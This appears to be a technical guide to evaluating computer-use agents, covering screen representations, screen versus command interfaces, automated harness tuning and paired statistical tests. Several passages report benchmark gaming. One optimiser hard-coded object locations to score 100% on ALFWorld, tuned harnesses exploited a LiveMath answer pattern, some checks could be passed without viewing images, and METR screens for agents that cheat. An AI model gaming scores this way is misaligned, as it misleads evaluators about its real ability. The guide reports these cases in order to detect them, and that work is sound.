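### How the screen's size changes a score

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V with smaller versions of screenshots on about 37 tasks. With plain screenshots, the score fell as the image shrank. This may be partly because the model still had to give coordinates in the pixels of the original screen. With set-of-mark labels, where the model only had to read numbers, reducing the image to 768 × 432 improved the score, but reducing it to a fifth of the original width and height lowered the score.

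Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* starts with resolution and scaling and calls click accuracy "the foundation". Instead of shrinking screenshots, designers can set the virtual machine's display to a size the model accepts, so the text stays sharp and the coordinates need no conversion. But a smaller display shows less at once, so the agent may have to scroll more, and some programs rearrange their controls.

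Such changes in layout can greatly reduce an agent's performance. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V with labels succeeded about half the time. When they moved the windows, shrank them or opened unrelated programs, performance fell by 60% to 80%. Current models may cope better, but every attempt should still start with the same display size and window positions.

When an evaluation compares several models, the designer can use one image size for all of them, as Jang and colleagues did, or the largest size each model accepts. A shared size gives every model the same input but limits models that can use more detail.

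### Choosing a representation for an evaluation

Screenshots alone, with the model's usual coordinate format, are the best default. They work with any program, and current models have had the most training with them. Shen and colleagues chose screenshots because they are available on every platform. *RiOSWorld* (2025) used them after early tests suggested that models could manage without accessibility trees or labels.

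An accessibility tree is worth adding if the product being evaluated will have one, or if the evaluation measures planning and missed clicks hide differences between models. The designer should first open the tree for each application and check that the controls have names. Results with and without a tree belong in separate tables because the agents received different information.

Labels are more useful for diagnosis. Shen and colleagues recommend them for finding out whether a model fails because it cannot locate a target or cannot plan the task. If success rises sharply when the model only has to choose a label's number, the problem was probably locating the target. If success does not rise, the designer should first check that the right elements had labels.

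The harness should save the exact image that the model received, the coordinates the model returned and the coordinates the harness clicked, with the time of each. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish a poor click from an error in converting the coordinates or a screenshot taken too early.

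## Replacing screen control with commands and code

An agent can do many desktop tasks without using the screen. Most programs keep their work in files or databases, which a script can read and change. Some also have a programming interface, a set of operations that other programs can call. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used LibreOffice's programming interface to find two slides with placeholders for speaker photos and make their backgrounds yellow. An agent working this way doesn't have to locate buttons, but it has to know how the program organises its data.

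### One change by mouse and by script

Suppose `bookings.xlsx` lists 500 room bookings, with the room in column B and the price in column C. The agent has to raise the price of the 60 large-hall bookings by 10%.

Editing the cells one by one takes a click and a typed value for each booking, or 120 actions. Scrolling through the sheet adds about 12 and saving adds two, for a total of about 134.

An agent that knows spreadsheets can instead type `=IF(B2="Large hall"; C2*1.1; C2)` into column D and fill it down to the last row. It then copies the results, pastes them over column C as plain values and deletes column D. Including saving the file, this takes about 14 actions.

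A script does the same work directly on the file:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("bookings.xlsx")
for row in book.active.iter_rows(min_row=2):
    if row[1].value == "Large hall":
        row[2].value *= 1.1
book.save("bookings.xlsx")
```

The agent needs three commands: one to print a few rows and learn the layout, one to run the script, and one to read the prices back. With 5,000 rows, the cell-by-cell method would take about ten times as many actions, while the other two methods would take no more. Much of the saving therefore comes from changing all the rows at once, which the spreadsheet program also allows on screen.

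The script also has risks. If the file is open in the spreadsheet program, the window still shows the old prices, and saving from there overwrites the new ones. The library openpyxl can also drop content it doesn't support, such as drawn shapes.

### Phone tasks without the screen

In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone agents need the screen. Android phones accept shell commands from a computer through a program called the Android Debug Bridge. To delete a video, for example, an agent using the screen took seven steps through menus and a search, while an agent using commands listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again.

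The tests used 116 tasks from AndroidWorld and 117 from MobileWorld, whose tasks are longer and more often involve several apps. The command agents received only terminal text, and their instructions banned screenshots and taps. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
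| mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus 2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus 2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8% | 13.3% |

General coding agents can do much of this work without a screen. The table doesn't show that commands are the better interface, because the two groups use different models. On MobileWorld's public ranking, Opus 4.7 scores 56.4% from screenshots, higher than its score with commands, though in a different harness.

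Gu and colleagues also wrote reference solutions that use commands, which solved 103 of the AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the MobileWorld tasks. Most of the remaining tasks involve images or recordings, such as taking a photo or copying the text of a receipt. The AndroidWorld solutions averaged 3.7 steps, while Claude Code averaged 15.2, about the same as GUI-Owl's 15.5. Commands therefore save few steps if the agent first has to discover where an app keeps its data.

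The command agents had a much larger lead on 45 additional kinds of task, such as listing all expenses above the average. They scored 60.7–68.9%, compared with 22.2–33.3% for the screen agents. Gu and colleagues chose these tasks because they are poorly suited to touchscreens, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary phone use.

### A database task that quoting errors spoiled

In the AndroidWorld results above, the command agents had four tools besides the shell: `sql` for database queries, `read-file`, `write-file` and `find-files`. When Gu and colleagues ran the agents without these tools, GPT-5.3 Codex lost 11.8 points in mini-swe-agent and 14.3 in Terminus 2. No other combination of model and harness changed by more than 1.4 points.

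Shell quoting caused part of the difference, because a command for the phone passes through two shells, one on the computer and one on the phone. The `sql` and `write-file` tools encode their text so that neither shell can change it.

In one task, GPT-5.3 Codex had to copy certain recipes from a text file into a recipe app's database. With only bash, quoting errors kept it from reading the existing recipes. It added the right recipes but stored NULL, the database's marker for a missing value, in two fields where the check required empty text, so the attempt failed after 17 steps. With the `sql` tool, the agent read the existing rows, copied their format and succeeded in 11 steps with 58% fewer input tokens.

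Another task involved a note with an apostrophe, in "Cafe L'amour". The agent succeeded in both versions, taking 17 steps with bash and 7 with `write-file`. Designers who give agents access to databases or remote devices should therefore provide a way to send text without shell quoting, even if the agents otherwise work well with a plain shell.

### The same tasks on old and new software

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) used the history of desktop programs to study what makes a programming interface easy for agents to use. They tested four releases of each of six programs, including the map program QGIS, the 3D program Blender and LibreOffice's Writer. They kept the agent harness, the models and the 255 tasks the same and changed only the installed release. The agent used the release's programming interface, not its screen. A task counted as solved if at least one of three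 attempts succeeded.

The newest release beat the oldest for both models and all six programs. In QGIS, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 65%. Wu and colleagues connect the gains to two kinds of change:

- **Operations became easier to find and understand.** QGIS's built-in descriptions grew by 20% per function. FreeCAD, a design program, replaced a workaround that stored model parameters in spreadsheet cells with an object made for them.
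- **Single operations did more of the work.** To colour a map by GDP in fixed steps, the agent had to build eleven classes by hand in QGIS 3.10, and failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. QGIS 3.44 has one operation that creates the classes from the step size, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

These explanations are less certain than the gains. Haiku used about 30% fewer operations per QGIS task in the newest release, but DeepSeek used slightly more even as its success rate also rose. A new release can also change a program's behaviour in ways unrelated to how easy its interface is to use.

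Reading results back remained difficult in every release. QGIS, for example, has an operation that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that returns it. Adding documentation didn't reliably help. With offline manuals, one of four models improved by 1.4 points and the other three got worse by 1.1 to 1.9.

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, which creates a set of commands for an installed program. It collects operations from the running program, tries them out and keeps those whose effects remain after saving and reopening the file. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a value with one that reads it. It also combines command sequences that recur in earlier runs, a method covered in the next section. The table shows results on 368 tasks in eight programs, with token counts for DeepSeek.

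| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program's own programming interface | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

The large saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in success. With single commands, DeepSeek completed 14 more tasks than with the original interface, but it did worse in two programs. Its score fell from 96.8% to 77.4% in FreeCAD and from 54.3% to 45.7% in Blender, where many operations depend on what the user has already selected or created. Generating the ANIS commands took 17 to 36 hours per program.

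DeepSeek's success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% when the instructions prohibited the commands for reading values. In one Blender task, the agent turned a chair by 180 degrees without knowing its starting direction. The command succeeded, but the chair still didn't face the table.

### When commands are missing

CLI-Anything, which generates command-line tools for desktop programs, scored low mainly because its tools lacked commands the tasks required. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when it compared these commands with screen control on 440 tasks in 18 programs, using the same goals, starting states and checks for both.

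The best screen agent, with GPT-5.4, solved 59.1% of tasks in an average of 456 seconds. The best command agent, with the newer GPT-5.5, solved 48.2% in 188 seconds. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checks tested. After Zhou and colleagues had a model add and repair commands, GPT-5.5 solved 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, not a fair result for the interface, because the repairs used the checks' requirements.

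The better interface also depended on the task. Commands worked better for a four-page diagram with many labelled boxes, which screen agents couldn't finish within their step limit. For chapter labels in the sound editor Audacity, screen control worked better because the program's menus had the necessary operation and the command set didn't handle it reliably.

### Agents that can click and run code

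Chen and colleagues found that simply adding a shell lowered the OSWorld scores of four existing screen agents by 2.5 to 11.5 points, even though an agent with both interfaces could in principle choose the better one for each step. They then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B to use either the screen alone or both interfaces, with comparable examples and the same practice tasks. The table shows success rates, with average steps in brackets.

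| Training | Screen only | Screen and shell |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 38.8% (31.6) | 18.4% (22.1) |
| Examples | 44.2% (26.3) | 46.0% (19.8) |
| Examples and practice with rewards | 50.4% (22.1) | 53.6% (14.0) |

The untrained model took fewer steps with the shell because it failed earlier. The trained model succeeded slightly more often with the shell than without it, and took far fewer steps. It used commands for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks, but used the screen for 74% of its steps in the Chrome browser.

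Stronger models can benefit from a mixed interface without special training. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents combine code, accessibility data and the screen. With this setup, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full, compared with 31.4% in the benchmark's official ranking, and cost 20% less. The gain is about four tasks out of 108, and the harnesses also differed in other ways.

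Mixing interfaces creates a new source of errors, because an action through one interface can make information from another out of date. For example, a command may open a dialog over a button the agent saw in its last screenshot. Before each click, Wang and colleagues' harness compares the current window layout with the layout in the agent's last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

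### What a score means when code is allowed

A check that reads only the saved spreadsheet can't distinguish a price the agent typed from one a script wrote. If the agent may use either method, the score measures whether it can complete the task by any available means. Wang and colleagues removed screenshots and mouse control from GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld, leaving code and accessibility data. The model scored 66.1%, compared with 65.6% with everything available. A good score when scripts are allowed is therefore no evidence that a model can read a screen or click accurately.

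A harness designed for screen control may accidentally let agents run other code too. OSWorld agents control the mouse by writing Python, so a harness that runs any Python they write would also run the `bookings.xlsx` script. Chen and colleagues' agent deliberately combines screen control with other code. In one step, it closed a menu with PyAutoGUI and then inspected the saved file with a document library.

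Editing the file directly is a valid solution if the evaluation measures whether an agent can get the work done and the real product would have the same access. The check should also cover damage that a script might cause, such as lost formulas or formatting. The rules should exclude direct edits if the score is meant to measure screen use, or if the product will work only through a window, such as a remote desktop.

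An evaluation that allows code should still limit the agent to the access it would have in practice. In MobileWorld, by Gu and colleagues, the command agents worked on a simulated phone with its usual protections removed and could query databases on the apps' servers. The agents' instructions recommended using passwordless administrator access. An ordinary phone assistant wouldn't have this access, so the MobileWorld scores may overstate what it could do with commands.

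Zhou and colleagues provide useful rules for testing screen use. The agent has to make every change through the program's visible interface, and may not open a terminal, scripting console or macro editor, even with the mouse. These rules would still allow the formula method for `bookings.xlsx`. *OS-Wizard* (2026) allows code commands, but only those that a user could also enter through the program's screen.

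Zhou and colleagues put their rules in the prompt and relied on the model to obey them. A stricter harness accepts only listed actions. Shen and colleagues' harness, for example, accepts only clicks, key presses, text entry and gestures. The agent could still use these actions to open a terminal from the desktop and type commands, so the designer should remove or block the terminal.

Tasks may also have shortcuts. One MobileWorld task requires the agent to identify photos of food, but its check uses only the ends of the file names, so an agent could pass without looking at any image. Neutral file names would prevent this. Tasks whose answers appear only on screen, such as finding the walking time between two places in Google Maps, are better still.

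If the rules allow both screen control and commands or code, the harness should log which one the agent used for each change. A reader can then see how many tasks the agent solved without using the screen.

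## Improving an interface from recorded runs

Even a careful first version of an interface has faults that appear only when an agent uses it. The designer can find them by reading trajectories, then fix them one at a time, rerunning the agent after each fix. SWE-agent's developers did this by hand in 2024, and several teams have since had coding agents do it. Either way, a change can raise the score on the tuning tasks without helping on any others.

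### The procedure

1. **Divide the tasks.** Development tasks are for finding faults, validation tasks for choosing between versions, and the rest for one final test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45, 10 and 34 tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes tuning on 50 tasks and testing on 450.
2. **Run the development tasks** and save the full trajectories.
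3. **Read the failed trajectories**, and a few successful ones that took unusually many turns.
4. **Sort the failures** into interface faults and model faults.
5. **Change one thing**, starting with the fault that affected the most tasks.
6. **Rerun** the development and validation tasks, and undo the change if it didn't help.
7. **Confirm the final version** on the unused tasks.

The final test works only once. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an automated search for cheaper harnesses, rejected any version that failed this test and never used the results to repair it. A designer who repairs the interface after seeing those results turns the test tasks into development tasks and needs new ones for testing.

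Summaries of trajectories take less time to read than the trajectories themselves, but they can be less useful for improving a harness. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, compared the two by having a coding agent rewrite harnesses for text classification. The harnesses it wrote had a median accuracy of 34.6% when it could read only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the trajectories themselves.

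To tell whether the tool or the model caused a failure, the designer can repeat the agent's call by hand. If a search for `is_leap` returned nothing although the name is in the project, the tool is at fault. If the agent searched for a word that isn't there, the model guessed wrongly. In unclear cases, the designer can correct the observation and resume the run from that turn a few times. If the model usually succeeds, the interface was probably responsible.

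### Signs of an interface fault

| Sign in the trajectory | Likely interface cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats an identical call | The output doesn't state whether the call worked, or what was wrong with it | Add a status line and a specific error message |
| Several edits fail in a row | The model doesn't know the format, or copies line numbers into the quoted text | Read the rejected edits, then change the format or its description |
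| A search returns nothing, but the text exists | The tool treats a pattern as literal text, ignores an option or searches the wrong directory | Correct the tool and its description |
| The run ends without an edit | The model calls tools that don't exist, or the budget runs out during the search | Check the last few calls |
| The agent keeps rereading one file | Truncation or masking removed text it still needs | Return more text, or keep it for longer |
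| A command runs until the time limit | The program is waiting for input | Add a session tool |
| The agent keeps checking finished work | The steps for submitting are unclear or start again after each check | Simplify them |
| The agent makes the same small change dozens of times | No command changes many items at once | Add one, or allow scripts |

Fixing a real fault doesn't always raise the score. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) had a coding agent try to improve Terminus-KIRA, a harness for Terminal-Bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Originally, 41 of the 89 attempts crashed or timed out, 11 of them because of a bug in the code that reads tool calls. One optimisation run fixed the bug and reduced crashes and timeouts to 27. Terminus-KIRA still solved 27 tasks, the same number as before, because other changes in that run made it fail as many previously solved tasks as it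 newly solved. Another run left the bug in place but shortened the text sent to the model, and Terminus-KIRA then solved 33 tasks.

### Why to change one thing at a time

Lee and colleagues' system also worked on Terminus-KIRA, where one attempt showed that making two changes at once can be misleading. The starting version scored 64.4% in the search. The optimiser found that fragments of an internal marker were leaking into the terminal output and confusing the model. It removed them but also rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself, and the score fell to 58.9%.

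Next, the optimiser changed how the agent submits its work. When the agent declared a task complete, Terminus-KIRA returned a checklist and asked for a second confirmation, but any command the agent ran to check its work cancelled the declaration. Some agents solved a task early and then repeated this cycle for 15 to 40 more steps. The optimiser removed the second confirmation but kept the new prompt, and the score was 57.8%.

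At that point, both repairs looked harmful. The optimiser restored the old prompt and kept only the marker repair and a guard against endless loops. This version scored 63.3%. The optimiser's own explanation was that the cleanup instructions had made agents delete files they still needed, and the recovery after the prompt was restored supports this.

The best version in this search kept the existing steps and added information. Before the model's first turn, the harness runs one command and puts the results in the prompt: the working directory, its files, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. This saves the two to four turns that agents typically spend finding this out.

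In a March 2026 account of their experiments, Ursekar and colleagues report that optimisers instructed to change one thing at a time made steadier but smaller gains. Freer instructions led to higher peaks and occasional severe losses. The slower method suits evaluation better because evaluators need to know what each change did.

A single rerun can also mislead. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using one version of an interface solved 11 of 15 validation tasks on the first run and 7 on the second. With the version finally chosen, the agent solved 11, 10, 11 and 11 over four runs. The next section covers how many runs a comparison needs.

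### VeRO and the preference for prompts

VeRO gives a coding agent another agent's code and past trajectories, along with a fixed number of evaluations. The coding agent reads the failures, edits the code and requests an evaluation, and it can return to any earlier version. VeRO blocks access to the final test tasks.

The study covered 105 such runs on five benchmarks, with at most eight evaluations each. All the agents under repair used GPT-4.1 mini. With the most successful setup, the average score rose from 7% to 26% on GAIA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and from 38% to 55% on the customer-service tasks of TAU-Bench Retail. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, probably because the model's reasoning limited them.

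After the first round of edits, the optimisers tried prompt changes more than half the time. Yet an optimiser that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters raised the average from 50% to 54%, while one that could change all the code raised it to 61%.

A prompt may not be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In *SoL-Pi*, the optimiser found that agents often edit a file and then run a test in a separate call. Prompting the model to combine the two was unreliable. The optimiser then gave the editing tools an optional argument for a follow-up command, which worked.

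### Agent S4

Agent S4, which Agashe and colleagues released in October 2026, builds interfaces for computer-use tasks without being told which attempts succeeded. It keeps the model and harness fixed and changes a repository of code and notes that the agent can use. The process has four steps:

1. An agent attempts 30 invented tasks with the current repository.
2. A second agent reads the trajectories and looks for apparent failures and wasted effort. If the first agent edited a spreadsheet cell by cell, for example, it might add a command that changes many cells at once.
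3. The second agent writes a new version, either by revising one repository or by combining two.
4. The system scores the new version on 15 real benchmark tasks, which the second agent never sees. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the basis for later ones.

The system therefore uses success labels only to choose between versions. Both agents used the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and the search produced 30 new versions.

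One result was a browser command that requests data from inside a page where the user is already logged in and returns it as text. In a task about an expense claim, an agent with only a mouse and keyboard opened receipts one by one and scrolled through card charges. With the new command, the agent read the mailbox and bank records directly.

With the final repository, the model completed 21.3% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full, 3.8 times as many as it did with a fixed interface. But the two setups also used different harnesses, so the table shows the steps separately.

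| Setup with Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed, out of 108 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate harness with screen control | 6 | 5.6% |
| Agent S4's harness, no repository | 17 | 15.7% |
| Starting repository | 21 | 19.4% |
| Evolved repository | 23 | 21.3% |

Most of the gain came from moving to a harness that lets the model run code. Evolution solved two more of the 108 tasks than the starting repository did, and those 108 include the 15 that guided the selection. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific programs, evolution raised the number of solved tasks from 93 to 99 out of 169. These gains are small, but they took little human work.

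Other automated systems change more than the interface. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes each failure to planning, actions or memory, revises the harness, and then trains the model on successful runs. Training changes the model, so the method doesn't suit an evaluation of the original one. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol learns design principles from 10% of the tasks and then builds a new harness for every remaining task. The principles raised the average score from 56.4% to 65.3%, but such a score depends partly on the model that builds the harnesses.

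### When the gain is specific to the tasks

An interface is overfitted if its gains depend on peculiarities of the tasks used for tuning. Wang and colleagues tested for this by having an automated method revise a shell-only harness on their 45 development tasks. On the 34 tasks not used for tuning, the average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. They suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve.

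Tuning also involves many attempts at the same tasks, and the extra tasks solved by retrying can be mistaken for improvements in the interface. Five rounds of harness revision, with the tests available as feedback, solved 79.0% of all 89 tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% for five attempts with the original harness.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain into three parts:

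gain = O + T + G

O is the number of points the new harness loses when the researchers disable its benchmark-specific shortcuts. T is the number the old harness gains when it uses as much computation as the new one. G is the rest of the score increase. Suppose tuning raises a score from 40% to 70%. If the new harness falls to 50% without its shortcuts, and the old one reaches 45% with equal computation, then O is 20 points, T is 5 and G is 5. G is an upper limit on the real improvement, because the researchers may not find every shortcut.

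Ding and colleagues applied this to three automated methods, including Meta-Harness. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one tuned harness reached 100% without calling the model, because the optimiser had written a 503-line program containing the usual locations of 47 objects.

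The standard protection is to test on tasks that were not used for tuning, but this can miss such shortcuts if those tasks share the same flaw. In 21 of 35 tuning questions from the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer every time, and all three methods learned to choose it. In the test set, one tuned harness correctly answered all 53 questions that included this option but only 22 of the other 71.

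Results were better on SWE-bench, where overfitting was detected in only one of five harnesses. Even so, two of the other four did worse than the original on unused tasks. Across the benchmarks, choosing the version with the best validation score helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in 6.

Tasks from a different benchmark are a stronger test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes tuning on five benchmarks at once and testing on five others. In one of Ursekar and colleagues' runs, an agent given a new verification tool solved five more of 87 GAIA tasks but eight fewer of 45 SimpleQA tasks, which were simple factual questions that didn't need the tool. The designer should also read every change before accepting it. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers are easy to spot in code.

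### When the gain is specific to the scoring script

An interface change can also suit the way a benchmark awards points. CREATE, a test of creativity, gives higher scores for larger sets of good, varied answers. Two of the methods that Ding and colleagues tested adapted by calling the model more often to collect more answers.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. The agent failed the recipe task in the previous section because it stored NULL where the check required empty text. Adding "never store NULL" to the tool description would raise the score, but that instruction would be wrong for many other databases.

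The person or program that tunes the interface should work from trajectories and pass or fail results, without access to the scoring code. Liu and colleagues fixed their measures and tolerances before the search began and did not let the optimiser change them.

### When the gain is specific to one model

Ursekar and colleagues had an optimiser tune agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, then ran the tuned agents with other models. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of their two optimisers, as the change in percentage points from the untuned agent. A dash means they didn't test that combination.

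| Model | GAIA | GPQA | SimpleQA | TAU-Bench Retail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini (used for tuning) | +13 | +5 | +11 | +34 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +2 | +2 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | −5 | – | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6 | – | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | +5 | +4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | +8 | −7 | – | – |

The closely related GPT-4.1 kept part of every gain, while three of the other models lost 5 to 7 points on one benchmark. Each loss is only about five to seven questions, so some may be due to chance. The changes covered prompts and control flow as well as tools.

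Other tuned harnesses have transferred better between models. Lee and colleagues used only GPT-OSS-20B to choose a method of retrieving worked examples for mathematics problems, and the method also improved the scores of four other models. The combined changes in *SoL-Pi*, which were tuned with GPT-5.6 Sol, cut costs by about a third for both that model and Opus 5, but slightly lowered their scores. Opus 5 used the changes less often, and the single change that produced the highest score was different for each model.

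When an evaluation compares models, the designer should read failed runs from all of them and test each interface change on all of them. Tuning on one model's failures can give that model an advantage that looks like greater ability. If each model has its own interface, each should get the same number of tuning rounds. A few rounds may be enough, since Ursekar and colleagues usually found the best version for tool-use tasks in the first half of a tuning run.

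## Measuring and reporting the effect of an interface

An evaluator who wants to compare models needs one common interface, while an evaluator who wants to estimate the most a model can do needs an interface suited to that model. A reader who mistakes one kind of score for the other will misinterpret it.

### One interface for every model, or the best one for each

A common interface gives every model the same tools, prompts and limits, but the score still depends on how well each model uses them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro through Terminus 2, the terminal-only harness from Terminal-Bench. It also ran the GPT models through OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the success rates from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* next to those the developers reported for their own models.

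| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |

The harness can change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus 2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' figures. The harness also changes the gap between a small model and a larger one. GPT-5.4 nano trails GPT-5.4 by 13.1 points in Terminus 2 but by only 2.6 in Codex.

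The developers' figures aren't a neutral alternative, because each developer chooses its own harness, limits and settings. CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, so the harness explains only part of the gap between 50.5% and OpenAI's 57.7%.

Switching to another common interface can also change the ranking of models. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested four models on 25 optimisation tasks in three harnesses. In one harness, GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 0.50, while Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21. In another, whose prompt told agents to keep improving their solution, Kimi K2.6 came first with 0.64. If the ranking matters, it is worth checking in at least two harnesses.

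Choosing the best interface for each model can inflate scores, because the evaluator may fit the interface to the test tasks, as the previous section described, or pick the luckiest result. If three interfaces are equally good for a model and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Evaluators can address this by choosing the interface on separate tasks, or by running the chosen one again and reporting only the new score.

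### What three evaluators do

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing what the best systems can do. It reports that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

As a compromise, Epoch AI's own harness for SWE-bench Verified gives every model bash, a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, so models from both companies have a familiar way to edit. Epoch AI also publishes separate results for Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the containers and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It gave the benchmark a new version number, reran key models and removed the older scores from the default graph. Without these changes, readers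 could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

Epoch AI's index of overall capability uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This works for estimating the upper end of a model's ability, but a model with scores recorded in more settings has more chances to get a high score by luck.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model would succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR uses a small development set to choose a harness for each model and fix spurious failures. METR then runs each task in a separate, larger test set six times. Afterwards, it looks for attempts in which the agent cheated and checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

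METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the organisation's general harnesses were limiting models' performance. Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better. Across many resamples of the results, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5% with GPT-5. Reading the failures was still necessary, because the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks. GPT-5 in Codex also ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

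The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and harnesses. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot and keeping test data out of the tuning. It also recommends fixing egregious failures and reporting methods that did not help. AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well, because a pass rate can't show whether a bug blocked the agent or whether a little more engineering would have solved more tasks.

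### Testing two interfaces on the same tasks

The effect of an interface is easier to isolate than the ability of a model. An evaluator can run one model on the same tasks with two interfaces, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results task by task.

In the 2024 SWE-agent experiments, the full system solved 54 of 300 tasks, and the version without a syntax check solved 45. The following breakdown of those totals is invented to show the calculation.

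| | Solved without the check | Failed without the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Solved with the check** | 30 | 24 |
| **Failed with the check** | 15 | 231 |

The 261 tasks with the same result in both versions don't favour either one. The evidence is in the other 39. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 39 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 15:

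p = 2 × [C(39, 24) + C(39, 25) + … + C(39, 39)] / 2³⁹ ≈ 0.20

A gap this large would therefore appear about one time in five even if there were no real difference, so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The standard error shows how precise the estimate is. With b tasks solved only by the first version, c solved only by the second, and n tasks in all, it is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

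The standard error of the difference is √(39 − 81/300) / 300, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the 3-point difference, from −1.1 to +7.1 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different tasks would give a standard error of 3.0 points. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error because a hard task is usually hard for both versions.

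### What a 3-point difference can show

The p-value depends on how many tasks only one version solved, as well as on the total scores. With 54 and 45 tasks solved, the difference is significant only if the weaker version solved at most four tasks that the stronger one missed. This condition is hard to meet because two runs of an identical agent often disagree on more than four tasks.

The 3-point losses from removing the syntax check and from keeping the full history are therefore each weak evidence by themselves. An equally strong reason to include a syntax check is that it catches broken code early. By contrast, SWE-agent solved 23 fewer tasks without its `edit` command, which is statistically significant however the two sets of solved tasks overlap.

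If two interfaces produce different outcomes on 13% of tasks, as in the example, the smallest significant difference in success rate under the exact test is about 9 points with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5 points with 300 tasks and 3.4 points with 500. An evaluator needs more than 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point effect. If the outcomes differ on five tasks or fewer, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, even if every difference favors the same interface.

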